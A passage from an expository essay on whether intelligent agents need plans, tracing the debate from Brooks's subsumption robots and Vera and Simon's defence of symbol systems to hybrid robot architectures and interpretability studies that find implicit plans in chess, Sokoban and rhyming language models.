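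This last step is an extrapolation, and the examples support it only weakly. A peg-inserting arm can get the information it needs from the contact between peg and surface, and a hopping machine can correct a bad hop on the next one. But in Agre and Chapman's errands with the library book and the ice cream, nothing in the freezer aisle indicates that the library should have come first, and melted ice cream can't be refrozen on the way. Someone also has to set the goal. A controller that maintains a given speed does not determine where the machine runs, and Brooks himself wrote that a "planner", in quotation marks, must arrange the physical constraints so that the peg has to go in. A factory engineer can do this once for one peg, but a household robot would have to do it for every new job.

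The abstraction-barrier argument also leaves the choice between a planner and a program open at every level. If a designer can put either one below a barrier, it makes sense to use whichever works there. What works for controlling motors is evidence about what will work for running errands only to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

### Layers and wires

Brooks's alternative was the subsumption architecture, which he describes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Each layer of a subsumption robot connects sensors to motors and produces its own behavior, such as avoiding obstacles, whereas no module in the sense-plan-act design can make the robot do anything without the others. Engineers test one layer in the world, leave it running, and add another on top.

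A layer consists of small machines joined by wires. Each machine has a few registers that hold numbers, some timers, and a fixed set of states. An incoming message overwrites the previous one, even if the machine has not used it yet. In the original version, the machines share no memory, so the robot has no central place for a map, a list of goals, or a plan.

A higher layer takes control by attaching a new wire to an existing one. In inhibition, a message on the new wire blocks the old wire. In suppression, the message also replaces the one it blocks, and the receiving machine treats it as if it had come from the original source. Both effects last for two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. A higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stops, the lower layer's behavior resumes.

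Brooks's first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, stronger for closer objects, and moved the robot in the direction of the sum, so Allen retreated when someone approached. The middle layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds and added it to those forces. The top layer picked a distant place and replaced the random heading with one toward that place. Because the lowest layer kept steering the robot away from obstacles, Allen did not always go where the top layer directed it, so the top layer had to measure the robot's actual movement and send corrections. The top layer monitored progress toward a goal, as PLANEX did for Shakey, but without a list of steps.

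### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert, a more ambitious robot programmed by Jonathan Connell, had to wander through offices, find an empty soda can, pick it up and bring it back to its starting point. It had a laser scanner, 30 infrared proximity sensors and an arm with sensors on the hand. Connell did not let it keep any information for longer than three seconds, and its behavior modules did not send each other messages. Each module generated a movement command from the sensor readings, and a network with fixed priorities selected which command reached the motors. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes how this design enabled Herbert to pick up a can.

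| What the sensors detect | What Herbert does |
|---|---|
| An object shaped like a soda can | The wheels move the body until the arm is in line with it |
| The wheels have stopped turning | The arm starts moving and searches in front of the robot |
| The sensors on the arm locate the can | The hand moves until the can is between its two fingers |
| Something interrupts the infrared beam between the fingers | The fingers close |
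| The hand is holding something | The arm pulls back |

No part of Herbert contains this list. The module that finds cans sends the arm no information about them, and the arm starts moving because the wheels have stopped. If a person puts a can between the fingers, Herbert grasps it and pulls back its arm as if it had found the can itself. An executive with a five-step plan would have to detect that someone had done most of the steps for it.

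Herbert used the same method for its return trip. It navigated by rules such as "after going south through a door, turn left", with one set for when its fingers were apart and another for when they were closed around a can. The position of its fingers therefore recorded which half of the job it was doing. To an observer, Herbert seemed to be making maps and planning paths, but it did neither.

Herbert's test record is weaker than its reputation suggests. Brooks reports tens of trials of finding cans, more than 100 successful pickups and many hours of navigation, but only one occasion when Herbert did the whole job. He blames the hardware, whose chips worked loose within about 15 minutes. Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found no record of a complete retrieval without a flaw. Both accounts could be true, because the one full run may have had flaws. But success at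 the parts does not guarantee success at the whole job, because a job with ten stages that each work 95 percent of the time will work only about 60 percent of the time.

The robots' lack of internal communication also caused problems. Gat quotes two engineers, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried subsumption and found that very similar states of the world could call for different actions in different contexts. Stationary wheels were Herbert's cue to reach for a can, but wheels can stop for other reasons. Hartley and Pipitone also found that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force them to redesign the entire controller. Brooks had a better experience with his six-legged robot Genghis, as his group added each new ability without altering the existing network.

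### The world as its own model

Brooks (1991) generalized from these robots in *Intelligence Without Representation*. He proposed dividing an intelligent system into parallel activities that each deal with the world directly, and advised designers to "use the world as its own model". A stored model is always incomplete and can be out of date, so a robot should look again instead of consulting its memory.

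He supported this with the history of evolution. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* dates single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, insects to 450 million years ago, people to 2.5 million years ago and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an organism can move and sense. He also considered another explanation that fits the dates equally well. Evolution may have sped up because symbols were a great invention, in which case AI researchers could reasonably start with them. Brooks replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than his, so his evolutionary argument also depends on how well the robots performed.

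A robot can use the world as its model only if its sensors are accurate. Gat gives the example of a smooth wall that seems to vanish from sonar because it reflects the sound away at an angle and no echo returns. A robot that relies only on its current readings may then drive into the wall, while one that remembers detecting it a moment ago can assume it is still there.

Many readers took the title of Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence Without Representation* literally. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he called criticism based on that reading invalid. He rejected the representations of traditional AI and any explicit representation of goals, but he allowed partial models built for particular tasks. His example was Toto, a robot by Maja Matarić that mapped its surroundings. Each time Toto recognized a new landmark, an unused piece of its network came to represent that place and formed links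 to the pieces for neighboring places. To send the robot somewhere, a user activated the piece for the destination. The activation spread along the links and directed the robot from one place to the next, without any part of the network storing a complete route.

This concession is larger than Brooks made it sound. Toto has a map, and Brooks says the map does whatever computation path planning requires. He still rejects a central model that a separate planner reads and an executive then acts on. Vera and Simon went further and counted his robots as symbol systems.

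### Making tea

Kirsh (1991) replied to Brooks in the same journal issue with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*. He read Brooks as claiming that about 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having the concept "red" means being able to recognize what red things have in common and to consider whether something else might be red too.

Kirsh accepted that much skilled activity needs no such thinking. In a jigsaw puzzle, the shapes of the pieces contain all the information a player needs, and trying a piece in a gap shows which corner matters. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player need not look ahead. He called such activity situation-determined.

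But he argued that many everyday tasks are different. Someone making tea for guests has to know how many are coming and provide enough water, cups and biscuits. Pouring and stirring may need no thought, but loading the tray does, because a good arrangement depends on what remains to be loaded and on the route to the parlor. Other tasks depend on what other people will do, on dangers out of sight, or on advice. If you hear that a friend has broken his legs, you will look for someone on crutches, although nothing in front of you has changed.

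Kirsh also asked how a household robot would choose between goals. It could open the refrigerator and choose based on the contents and its strongest need, which works if it has only hunger and thirst to satisfy. A person also considers taste, diet and cost, and may skip an unappealing breakfast because of a good lunch later. Failures raise a similar problem. When a radio repairman's usual fixes fail, he reasons about how the radio works to decide what to test next. A subsumption robot can only fall back on another behavior that its designers provided, but the same failure may need different remedies on different occasions.

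These are examples, not measurements, and Kirsh admitted that the percentage depends on how one counts abilities. Brooks also answered critics who listed things his robots could not do. He wrote that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. This is a good defense of his research program, but not of his claim in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the approach could "cover the whole story" of human intelligence.

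Kirsh's account also explains why it is difficult to extend Brooks's method from controlling motors to running errands. The method works where the present situation contains enough information to choose an action, and where a wrong choice does no lasting damage. Tasks such as making tea and running errands often fail to meet one or both conditions. However, they do not necessarily require a plan that works as a program. Kirsh included remembering past cases, posting reminders and taking advice among the kinds of thinking that use concepts, and none of these needs a complete list of steps.

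### Tests outside the robot laboratory

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni objected to Brooks's choice of test, arguing that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. He proposed software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments need less money and expertise. This avoids much of Brooks's complaint about simulations, because an operating system exists to serve its users, not to make an agent look good, and a file that an agent deletes is really gone. But the agent receives file names as exact text, so it doesn't face the perceptual problem that Brooks considered the hardest. Success in software would show that planners can work where objects come with labels, but it wouldn't address his doubts about whether they can work in rooms where objects have none.

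Joanna Bryson tested another of Brooks's principles, that a robot's activities should run in parallel without a hierarchy. The experiments in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* use Toby Tyrrell's simulated world, in which a small animal has to eat, drink, escape predators, keep clean, sleep in its den and find mates. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies. It usually misidentifies anything that isn't right beside it.

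Tyrrell's best controller kept all the animal's goals active all the time. Every goal added to or subtracted from the score of each possible action, and the animal took the action with the highest total, which allowed compromises that served several goals. Bryson's controller, Edmund, went through a short list of drives in order of priority, with fleeing from predators above mating and mating above feeding. It followed a small stored plan for the first drive that applied, ignored the rest, and checked the list again after each action. The table gives the average number of matings in Tyrrell's standard world and three variants, with his original food supply and with a much smaller one.

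| World | Edmund, usual food | Tyrrell's controller, usual food | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's controller, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund did better in three of the four worlds, and its margin was much larger when food was scarce. It did worse in the third variant, in which running and mating used much less energy. With the usual food supply, the overall difference across the four worlds was not statistically significant. Edmund was also simpler, with 26 numerical thresholds compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's controller. Bryson concluded that ignoring some information can be worth the loss because it makes a good controller easier to design.

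Several things weaken Bryson's result as evidence against Brooks. She knew the scores she had to beat and chose six of Edmund's thresholds by trying random values in 4,400 runs. Tyrrell's controller shares subsumption's constant parallel activity but is a different design, and Brooks would not have accepted a simulation as the main test. Bryson also wrote Edmund's plans by hand, so Edmund never constructs a plan itself. The experiments support using stored plans with priorities and frequent checks, but they don't settle whether an agent should also have a planner.

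### Three layers

By the early 1990s, many robot builders were using both planners and behaviors. Gat, describing how this happened, recounts that he and his colleagues built Tooth, a small robot that collected foam coffee cups and took them to a light, and an outdoor robot called Rocky III. Both ran dozens of trials without failing, though they had an easier job than Herbert. But giving either robot a different task required rewriting its program. At least three groups, working more or less independently, solved this problem in nearly the same way. Connell, one of the designers, kept a form of subsumption in the middle of his new system and put a planner above it.

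The resulting design has three layers that run at the same time. The controller contains fast feedback loops for jobs such as following a wall, with little or no memory. The sequencer chooses which loops should run now, and the deliberator does slow work such as searching for a route. Gat explains the division by the information each layer keeps. The controller uses information about the present, the sequencer also stores information about the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future.

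The critics had the most influence on the sequencer. Gat says its design is modeled on how people follow instructions, and he cites Suchman as well as Agre and Chapman. A sequencer can respond when a step turns out unexpectedly and can manage several tasks at once, so it does much more than the executive in the plan-as-program view.

Gat's robot Alfred entered two events at a contest in 1993. In the first, it had to leave an office full of furniture by one of three doors and cross an area full of boxes. It tried the doors in turn, without planning, and came second. In the other, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map but did not know where on the map it was. It followed a wall and recorded its turns until its deliberator could match them to only one place on the map. The deliberator then searched for routes. Alfred was the only robot to finish, but it had no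 sensor for coffeepots, so someone had to tell it when it was near one.

Chapman had doubted that combining planners with reactive systems would help, and Brooks made a related objection in *Intelligence Without Reason*. He thought such hybrids suffered from the "horizon effect", a term from computer chess, where a program misses any threat just beyond the depth of its search. He wrote that adding reactive behaviors only moved the planner's limitations a little further away.

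Alfred shows how a hybrid can escape both objections. Because its lower layers handled furniture and walls, the deliberator had to consider only the layout of a small maze, which it could search exhaustively. The robot could also move before the deliberator had finished. Chapman was right that a general planner would have been too slow, but Alfred did not need one. Gat concluded that planning alone was not enough to produce intelligent behavior, but that this was no reason to abandon it.

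### Spacecraft, vacuum cleaners and backflips

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft then about 60 million miles from Earth. Its planner produced schedules that left some flexibility in when each activity began. A second component, the executive, was written in a language that Gat had designed. It chose the exact start times and carried out the details, while a third component diagnosed faults. Planning took so long on the spacecraft's computer that each schedule reserved time for making the next one.

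Engineers simulated several faults during the test. In one, the camera would not switch off, so the executive could not complete the plan and requested a new one, which the planner supplied. The most serious problem was a real timing error on the second day, which left two processes in the executive waiting for each other, and ground controllers had to stop the run. A shorter test three days later achieved the remaining objectives.

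Remote Agent showed that a planner and executive can run a real machine. But space suits planners unusually well, because little happens there unexpectedly and power and time are scarce enough to make scheduling worthwhile. Gat had pointed out that "fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the environment changes. A planner that needs hours can be fast enough for a spacecraft but too slow for a robot in a corridor full of people.

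In 1990 Brooks co-founded iRobot, which began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, in 2002. The early models worked much as Brooks had recommended, and millions of people bought them. They had no map. They moved in spirals, followed walls and turned away when they hit something, and they cleaned most of a room by crossing it many times. Vacuuming is close to Kirsh's jigsaw puzzle, since cleaning one spot never makes another harder to clean. Even so, in 2015 iRobot introduced a Roomba with a camera and a map. It cleaned in rows and could recharge and then resume where it had stopped.

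Planning also returned to a level of robot control that Brooks thought it had left for good. Raibert founded Boston Dynamics, whose humanoid robot Atlas ran and did backflips on an obstacle course in 2021. Its controller used a model of the robot's body to predict its motion a short time ahead, chose forces and movements accordingly, and repeated the calculation many times a second. This method, called model-predictive control, is a form of planning in which the robot carries out only the start of each plan before making another. Gat had written that a controller could contain a planner if someone built a fast enough one, and by 2021 faster computers and better methods had made this possible for a running robot.

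Both sides were partly wrong. Robots that build a complete model, make a plan and then carry it out gave way to designs that keep reacting while they plan. But Brooks's prediction that designers would eventually need no planner also failed. Robots still need planners for high-level tasks such as working out routes and schedules, and to some extent for low-level control, where Brooks had found his best examples.

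### Robots that take instructions from themselves

Many robot systems of 2025 and 2026 again pair a slow part that reasons with a fast part that controls movement, although their builders now train both parts instead of programming them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one such pair. A reasoning model looks at the scene, searches the web if necessary, and gives instructions in ordinary language. A second model turns each instruction and the camera images into movements. In one demonstration, a robot had to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules. It could not learn those rules by looking at the objects, so this is the sort of task for which Kirsh thought perception would not be enough.

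In Google DeepMind's own tests, the pair got further through long tasks than the second model did alone. The pair did less well when a general-purpose model replaced the specialized reasoning model, so the gains depend on the quality of the planner as well as on having one. The instructions work roughly as Agre and Chapman said plans should, because the second model receives a few words and has to work out from what it sees how they apply.

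The company Figure divides control of its humanoid robots among networks that run at different speeds. In its system Helix, announced in 2025, a model that interprets images and language updates its output seven to nine times a second, and a smaller network controls the upper body 200 times a second. A version from January 2026 added a third network, which runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. The three networks resemble Gat's three layers, except that the top one sends the next a list of numbers instead of a plan in words. It also revises those numbers several times a second, so the robot is never committed to a long sequence of actions.

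Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, tested how much written instructions contribute. Its 2025 model, π0.5, cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes it was not trained in. A single network first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements for it. In the company's comparison, this full system did better than versions that took their subtasks from GPT-4, which had no training on the robot, or even from a person. The second-best version had learned to predict subtasks during training but wrote none while it worked. Much of the benefit thus came from learning how household jobs divide into steps, and it remained when the robot didn't write the steps down.

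## Whether an agent with no written plan can still be planning

Physical Intelligence's household robot kept much of its advantage when it no longer wrote down its subtasks, so its network still contained something it had learned about the order of the work. Agre, Chapman and Brooks had little reason to consider this possibility, because they had designed their machines themselves and knew that no list of steps was stored in them. They concluded that the order in the behavior came from the machines' interaction with their surroundings. That conclusion is sound for Pengi and Herbert but is a poor general rule. A person may decide to leave a party at eleven without ever putting the decision into words, and a trained network may contain information that its builders did not put there and cannot find by reading its code.

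### What Vera and Simon count as a symbol

The best-known defense of the older view is *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993). Herbert Simon had argued for decades, with Allen Newell, that intelligence consists in processing symbols, and Vera and Simon argued that the critics had never left this framework. In their account, symbols are patterns that a system can compare, behaving one way if they match and another way if they don't. A pattern is a symbol if it denotes something, meaning that the system can use it to access that thing and affect it or be affected by it. Symbols need not be words, and the system need not be conscious of them.

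By this definition, Pengi is full of symbols. "The bee that is chasing me" denotes whichever bee is doing the chasing. Vera and Simon point out that "this" and "she" also refer to different things at different times, and they are still symbols. Pengi's markers also have to be inside the program, since nobody marks the bees themselves. Brooks's robots are "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because they convert sonar echoes into numbers, combine them, compare the result with a threshold and send a command to the motors.

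A machine that acted intelligently without any internal pattern that denoted anything would refute this position, but Vera and Simon use "denote" so broadly that almost no machine could qualify. They hold that even a wired-in link from sensor to muscle involves denotation, because the incoming impulse denotes whatever caused it and the outgoing signal denotes the action. On that reading, the current in a doorbell is a symbol of the visitor. They also require a symbol system to have a memory, which rules out the doorbell but also rules out a simple reflex.

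A machine's use of symbols is therefore little evidence of whether it plans. Vera and Simon treat the two questions separately because they accept that one symbol can trigger another with no planning in between. By their criterion, a system does little or no planning if its memory contains neither an explicit plan nor an elaborate structure of goals while it performs a task.

### Two ways to move three disks

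They illustrate this sign with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and disks of different sizes. All the disks start on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them to peg C one at a time without putting a disk on a smaller one.

One program solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by recursion. To move three disks to C, its goals are to move the top two to B, move the largest to C, and then move the other two onto it. It breaks down each two-disk goal in the same way and keeps the unfinished goals in a list called a goal stack. It doesn't need to look at the disks, but if someone secretly moves one, the program is, in the article's words, "in deep and incurable trouble".

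The other program keeps no goal stack. Before each move, it finds the largest disk that is not yet on C and checks whether it can go there. If not, it finds the largest disk in the way and checks whether that one can go to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a disk it can move. After the move, it starts again from the disks' current positions. With three disks, numbered from smallest to largest, it proceeds as follows.

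| Move | Largest disk not yet on C | Largest disk in its way | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2, which is itself under 1 | Moves 1 to C |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Moves 2 to B |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Moves 1 to B |
| 4 | 3 | None | Moves 3 to C |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Moves 1 to A |
| 6 | 2 | None | Moves 2 to C |
| 7 | 1 | None | Moves 1 to C |

In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, a recursive program makes the same seven moves as a program that chooses each move by looking at the disks. Someone watching an undisturbed run could not tell which program was running, so orderly behavior is no evidence of a stored plan. The difference appears only when someone rearranges the disks during a run, because only the program that looks at them can continue from any arrangement.

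Vera and Simon report that people new to the puzzle often use versions of the perceptual method and move toward the recursive one as they improve. This counts against the view that only beginners need to plan. Acting on what is in view can also lead to errors. Jill Larkin wrote a program that solves problems using cues from the objects in front of it, and compared it with people making coffee. Of the 100 errors she observed, 70 occurred because important information was out of sight, such as whether the pot was already full.

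### The canoe again

In Suchman's example, a canoeist falls back on skill once in the rapids, but Vera and Simon answer that experienced canoeists keep using the planned route. They dodge rocks when they have to and then steer back to the route, and a good route leaves fewer rocks to dodge. In their view, most plans are strategies, which select each action based on current information about the situation.

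This is a reasonable description of good planning, but accepting it means giving up the view that the critics were attacking. An executive that follows a fixed list is not a strategist in this sense. The definition is also broad enough to fit a universal plan, which likewise selects each action from the current situation. Pengi would then have a plan too, but Agre had refused to use the word so broadly.

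Vera and Simon also read Suchman as denying that plans have any causal effect on action, although they concede in a footnote that she lets a plan set the starting conditions. The footnote is right, so the two sides agree on that point. The remaining factual question is whether the paddler still has the route in mind halfway down the rapids and steers by it, and neither side had data on this.

### The replies of 1993

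The same issue of *Cognitive Science* carried four replies, among them Suchman's *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). The most detailed came from William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Clancey (1993) objects that Vera and Simon use "symbol" for two different things. A person reading a recipe interprets it, and may interpret it differently on a later reading. A biologist can also treat a stretch of DNA as a code, but the organism carrying it doesn't interpret it. Clancey calls the recipe a first-person symbol and the DNA a third-person one. Pengi's markers are like the DNA, because they stand for things without Pengi interpreting them. He adds that a term covering vending machines, expert systems, cats and people does not help anyone design a better robot.

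Clancey accepts that people plan, but he holds that they read and follow plans as part of their activity, not in a hidden process behind it. Telling yourself what you will do next already changes how you see the situation and act in it, rather than leaving an instruction for some inner executive to look up later. He proposes that the underlying groups of neurons, which link perception with movement, form anew during each activity, an idea he takes from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. He describes these proposals as highly simplified hypotheses, and they were far from established.

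In *Situativity and Symbols*, Greeno and Moore (1993) turned the dispute into a question of which kind of activity is basic. Vera and Simon treated situated action as a special kind of symbol processing, suited to fast and complex surroundings, while Greeno and Moore preferred to treat symbol use as a special kind of situated activity. Both descriptions can fit the same facts, so the choice depends on which leads to better research.

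Agre replied to Vera and Simon in *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993). He later called the debate frustrating because they had treated every departure from mentalism, which explains behavior by what is inside the head, as a form of behaviorism. Their article gives him some support, since they say in a footnote that situated action bears "a striking resemblance to classical S-R behaviorism". Agre wanted to explain behavior by patterns of interaction between an agent and its surroundings, which is neither mentalism nor behaviorism.

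Whether Pengi's markers are symbols is a question about the word "symbol", since both sides agree on what the markers do. Two other disagreements are about facts. One is whether the internal states that guide action resemble sentences, in that an agent could read and reinterpret them. The other is whether an agent in the middle of a task uses information about later steps to choose the present one. In 1993 nobody could examine this second question in a system that had learned its skill, but researchers have since learned to read and alter the internal states of neural networks.

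### Three tests for an implicit plan

An implicit plan is information about future steps that is held inside a system and affects its present action, though nobody has written the plan out. To say that a system has one is to claim that it passes three tests:

- An observer can read future steps from the system's internal state, more accurately than from the situation alone.
- Changing that state changes what the system goes on to do, in the way the reading predicts.
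- Both results hold in situations that the observer did not use to find the state.

Researchers usually apply the first test by training a probe, a small statistical model that predicts something from a network's internal activity. The comparison with the situation matters because a chess position, for example, already determines the best continuation. A powerful enough probe could compute that continuation itself, and researchers might then wrongly credit the network with computing it.

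Even a fair probe can mislead about whether a network is planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a network's present state might predict its later output. The network may have computed something for later use, which the paper calls pre-caching, or the information it needs now may also be useful later, which the paper calls breadcrumbs. Wu, Morris and Levine trained models with no incentive to prepare for later words. The results suggested mostly breadcrumbs in ordinary text, with more pre-caching in larger models.

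The second test also answers part of Clancey's objection. A probe alone shows only that an observer can read information in the system's state, as a biologist reads DNA. If altering that state redirects the system's behavior as predicted, the system itself uses the information, even if it never interprets it as a person interprets a recipe.

Of the two Hanoi programs, the recursive one passes the tests easily because its goal stack is an explicit plan. The perceptual one fails the first test because, after each move, it retains no information about later moves beyond what the disks show. Pengi is a borderline case. The position of its marker shows which bee it is attacking, and moving the marker would redirect the attack, so Pengi has a target. But its circuit contains nothing about the four steps of the two-cube attack that an observer could read in advance.

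### A chess network's next move but one

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines the network with a search. The study used the network without the search, so it selected each move in a single pass. The network processes the 64 squares of the board as separate units, so researchers can examine its activity at each square.

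The team chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. The winning move in these puzzles typically makes sense only because of the move the player makes after the opponent's reply. The team changed a detail of each position so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied the activity at one square into a run on the original puzzle. Copying made little difference for most squares, but it often made the network much worse at finding the winning move when the square was the one where the player's later move would land, even though that move was still two turns away.

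One component of the network also carries information from this square back to the square of the immediate move, and blocking that link made the network worse at finding the solution. A simple probe predicted the player's following move with 92 percent accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

This is good evidence against the idea that the network only matches positions to suitable moves. The network passes the first test and partly passes the second. The interventions mostly disrupted its choice of the present move and did not make it carry out a different continuation. The puzzles were also chosen to require looking ahead, so the 92 percent figure doesn't measure how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, found signs that the same network processes information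 up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies a great deal with the position.

The network also discards what it has found and starts over when it receives the next position. Vera and Simon describe a chess master's calculation in much the same way, as a means of choosing one move without committing to the rest. An agent that plans like this can still drift between two ways of winning, as the earlier network without search did.

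### Routes on a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a better game in which to look for a lasting plan. The player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Sokoban therefore lacks the feature that Kirsh said made jigsaw puzzles easy, which is that a correct step never spoils a later one.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies a type of agent that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. The agent learns only from rewards, and its designers gave it no planner, search procedure or model of the game. Its network has three layers, runs three times before each move, and carries an internal state from one move to the next that could hold a plan.

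For each square of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". The probes were simple and used only the network's activity for that square or its immediate neighbors, so they could not easily have solved the puzzle themselves. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes for the agent and the boxes. Early in a puzzle the routes were often incomplete or wrong, but they improved as the network went on computing.

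To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels in which a short path and a long one led to the same place. By altering the network's state to represent the long path, they could make the agent take it. This was the second test in its full form, because the researchers specified a different course of action and the agent carried it out. The agent's routes also became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the same time as the routes appeared.

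Taufeeque and colleagues, a separate group, had reached similar results with their own copy of the agent in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024). They also controlled the agent's later actions by changing its internal state, and they noticed that it sometimes walked in circles before a hard puzzle, which gave it more time to compute. They then modified the network to play on boards larger than the ten-by-ten grids used in training, and it solved difficult levels of a kind not included in its training. This is strong support on the third test, although all the levels were Sokoban.

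In a 2025 follow-up, some of the same researchers reverse-engineered part of the network's mechanism. Some channels in the network represent movement in a particular direction, and others extend a route square by square, both forward from a box and backward from a target. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activity survives. This resembles a textbook search method, but the network handles each box separately and, unlike STRIPS, never builds a single description of the whole future board.

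### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nothing in this procedure requires it to choose the end of a line before it begins the line. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, writing freely until the last word of a line and then choosing one that fit.

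Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it did this, they broke the model's activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable words or ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green". In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a word this way made the model end the line with it 70 percent of the time.

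The changes to the rest of the line are better evidence of planning than the change to its last word. If the model had only stored a preference for "green", it could have written the same line and put "green" at the end, whether or not the result made sense. Instead, it changed the words leading up to "green" so that the ending fit. But the team found features for a planned word in only about half the poems it examined. Either the method misses some plans or the model often writes without them, and the experiment does not show which.

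Attempts to repeat the finding differ on how common such planning is. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues (2025) set out causal criteria similar to the second test and applied them to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. The model improvised on the rhyming task. On short programming problems it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next.

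*What's the Plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method on many models. A single adjustment to a model's activity at the end of the first line could change both the rhyme of the second line and the words leading up to it. The paper concludes that implicit planning is widespread and begins in models with about one billion parameters, fewer than the model that Nainani and colleagues found improvising has.

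The two studies set different standards, which may explain some of the conflict. A model can settle on a sound, such as "-ight", without having chosen a word, and steering it toward that sound will still affect the rest of the line. This seems to count as a plan if a plan can leave some things undecided, but it involves less than choosing "rabbit" in advance. All these steering experiments also share a weakness. They show that a model can use information about the ending when someone supplies it, but only evidence from runs without steering shows that the model produces that information on its own.

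### A plan without an executive

Of these systems, the Sokoban agent is the clearest case against inferring that an agent doesn't plan because nobody can find a written plan in it. Vera and Simon's sign of planning would have been as misleading as the critics' inference, because anyone who looked for an explicit plan or a goal stack in the agent's design would have found neither. The network did contain the information, but researchers needed probes to find it and interventions to show that it affected the agent's behavior. The older argument about Pengi still holds, because its builders knew what the circuit contained, but it doesn't extend to networks that have learned their skill from millions of moves.

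The experiments give no comparable support to the plan-as-program view. The Sokoban agent has no marker for a current line of instructions and no separate part that carries out its routes. The same network stores the routes, processes the board before every move and keeps revising the routes, so the agent can change course without first failing and returning control to a planner. The rhyming model settles the end of a line in advance and chooses the words before it as it writes. It works from a sketch, like Miller, Galanter and Pribram's letter-writer. Agre and Chapman's account of improvisation also left room for anticipation, though they expected the designer to supply it.

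Vera and Simon could fairly call the routes on the Sokoban board symbols, since they denote future moves and guide present ones. Clancey could answer that the agent cannot read its routes, explain them to a partner or notice that they are ambiguous, as people can with directions to the subway. Both would be right, and the experiments give no reason to prefer one use of the word "symbol" over the other.

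Finding a route inside a network does not show how Suchman's photocopier users made sense of somebody else's instructions. The plans that researchers have found so far are also short. They cover a few chess moves, one small warehouse or one line of verse, in settings where everything relevant is in view or in the text. Nobody has yet traced an implicit plan through a day's work with interruptions, and a plan would have to last through such a day to explain what an agent does.

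## Whether plan-governed agency is a coherent model

An agent is plan-governed if the plans it has adopted explain and guide what it does. People assume this about one another all the time, for example when they say that a colleague is at the airport because she is flying to Denver. The work of Suchman, Agre, Chapman and Brooks supports a general argument against this assumption:

1. A plan controls behavior only if it fixes what the agent does in every situation it meets.
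2. No plan that a limited agent can make does this in an open world, where things happen that the agent did not foresee.
3. Where the plan is silent or ambiguous, something other than the plan fixes the action.

The conclusion is that plans do not control behavior in an open world. None of the critics put the argument in exactly this form, and its standard for control comes from the plan-as-program view they attacked. Agre and Chapman's examples of closed doors and nearby pens support the claim that plans are incomplete. So does Ginsberg's count of universal plans, although he used it against systems like Pengi. Suchman's photocopier users and the walkers looking for the subway had to supply what their instructions left out.

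The first two premises already imply the conclusion. The third answers a defender of planning who says that further plans fill every gap.

### Control without complete instructions

A household budget shows that control does not always require complete instructions. A family that decides to spend at most $150 a week on food has not settled what to eat on Tuesday, but the decision affects most of what they buy. They skip steak and look for cheaper meals, and they would buy different groceries if the budget were larger, so it is natural to say that the budget controls their spending.

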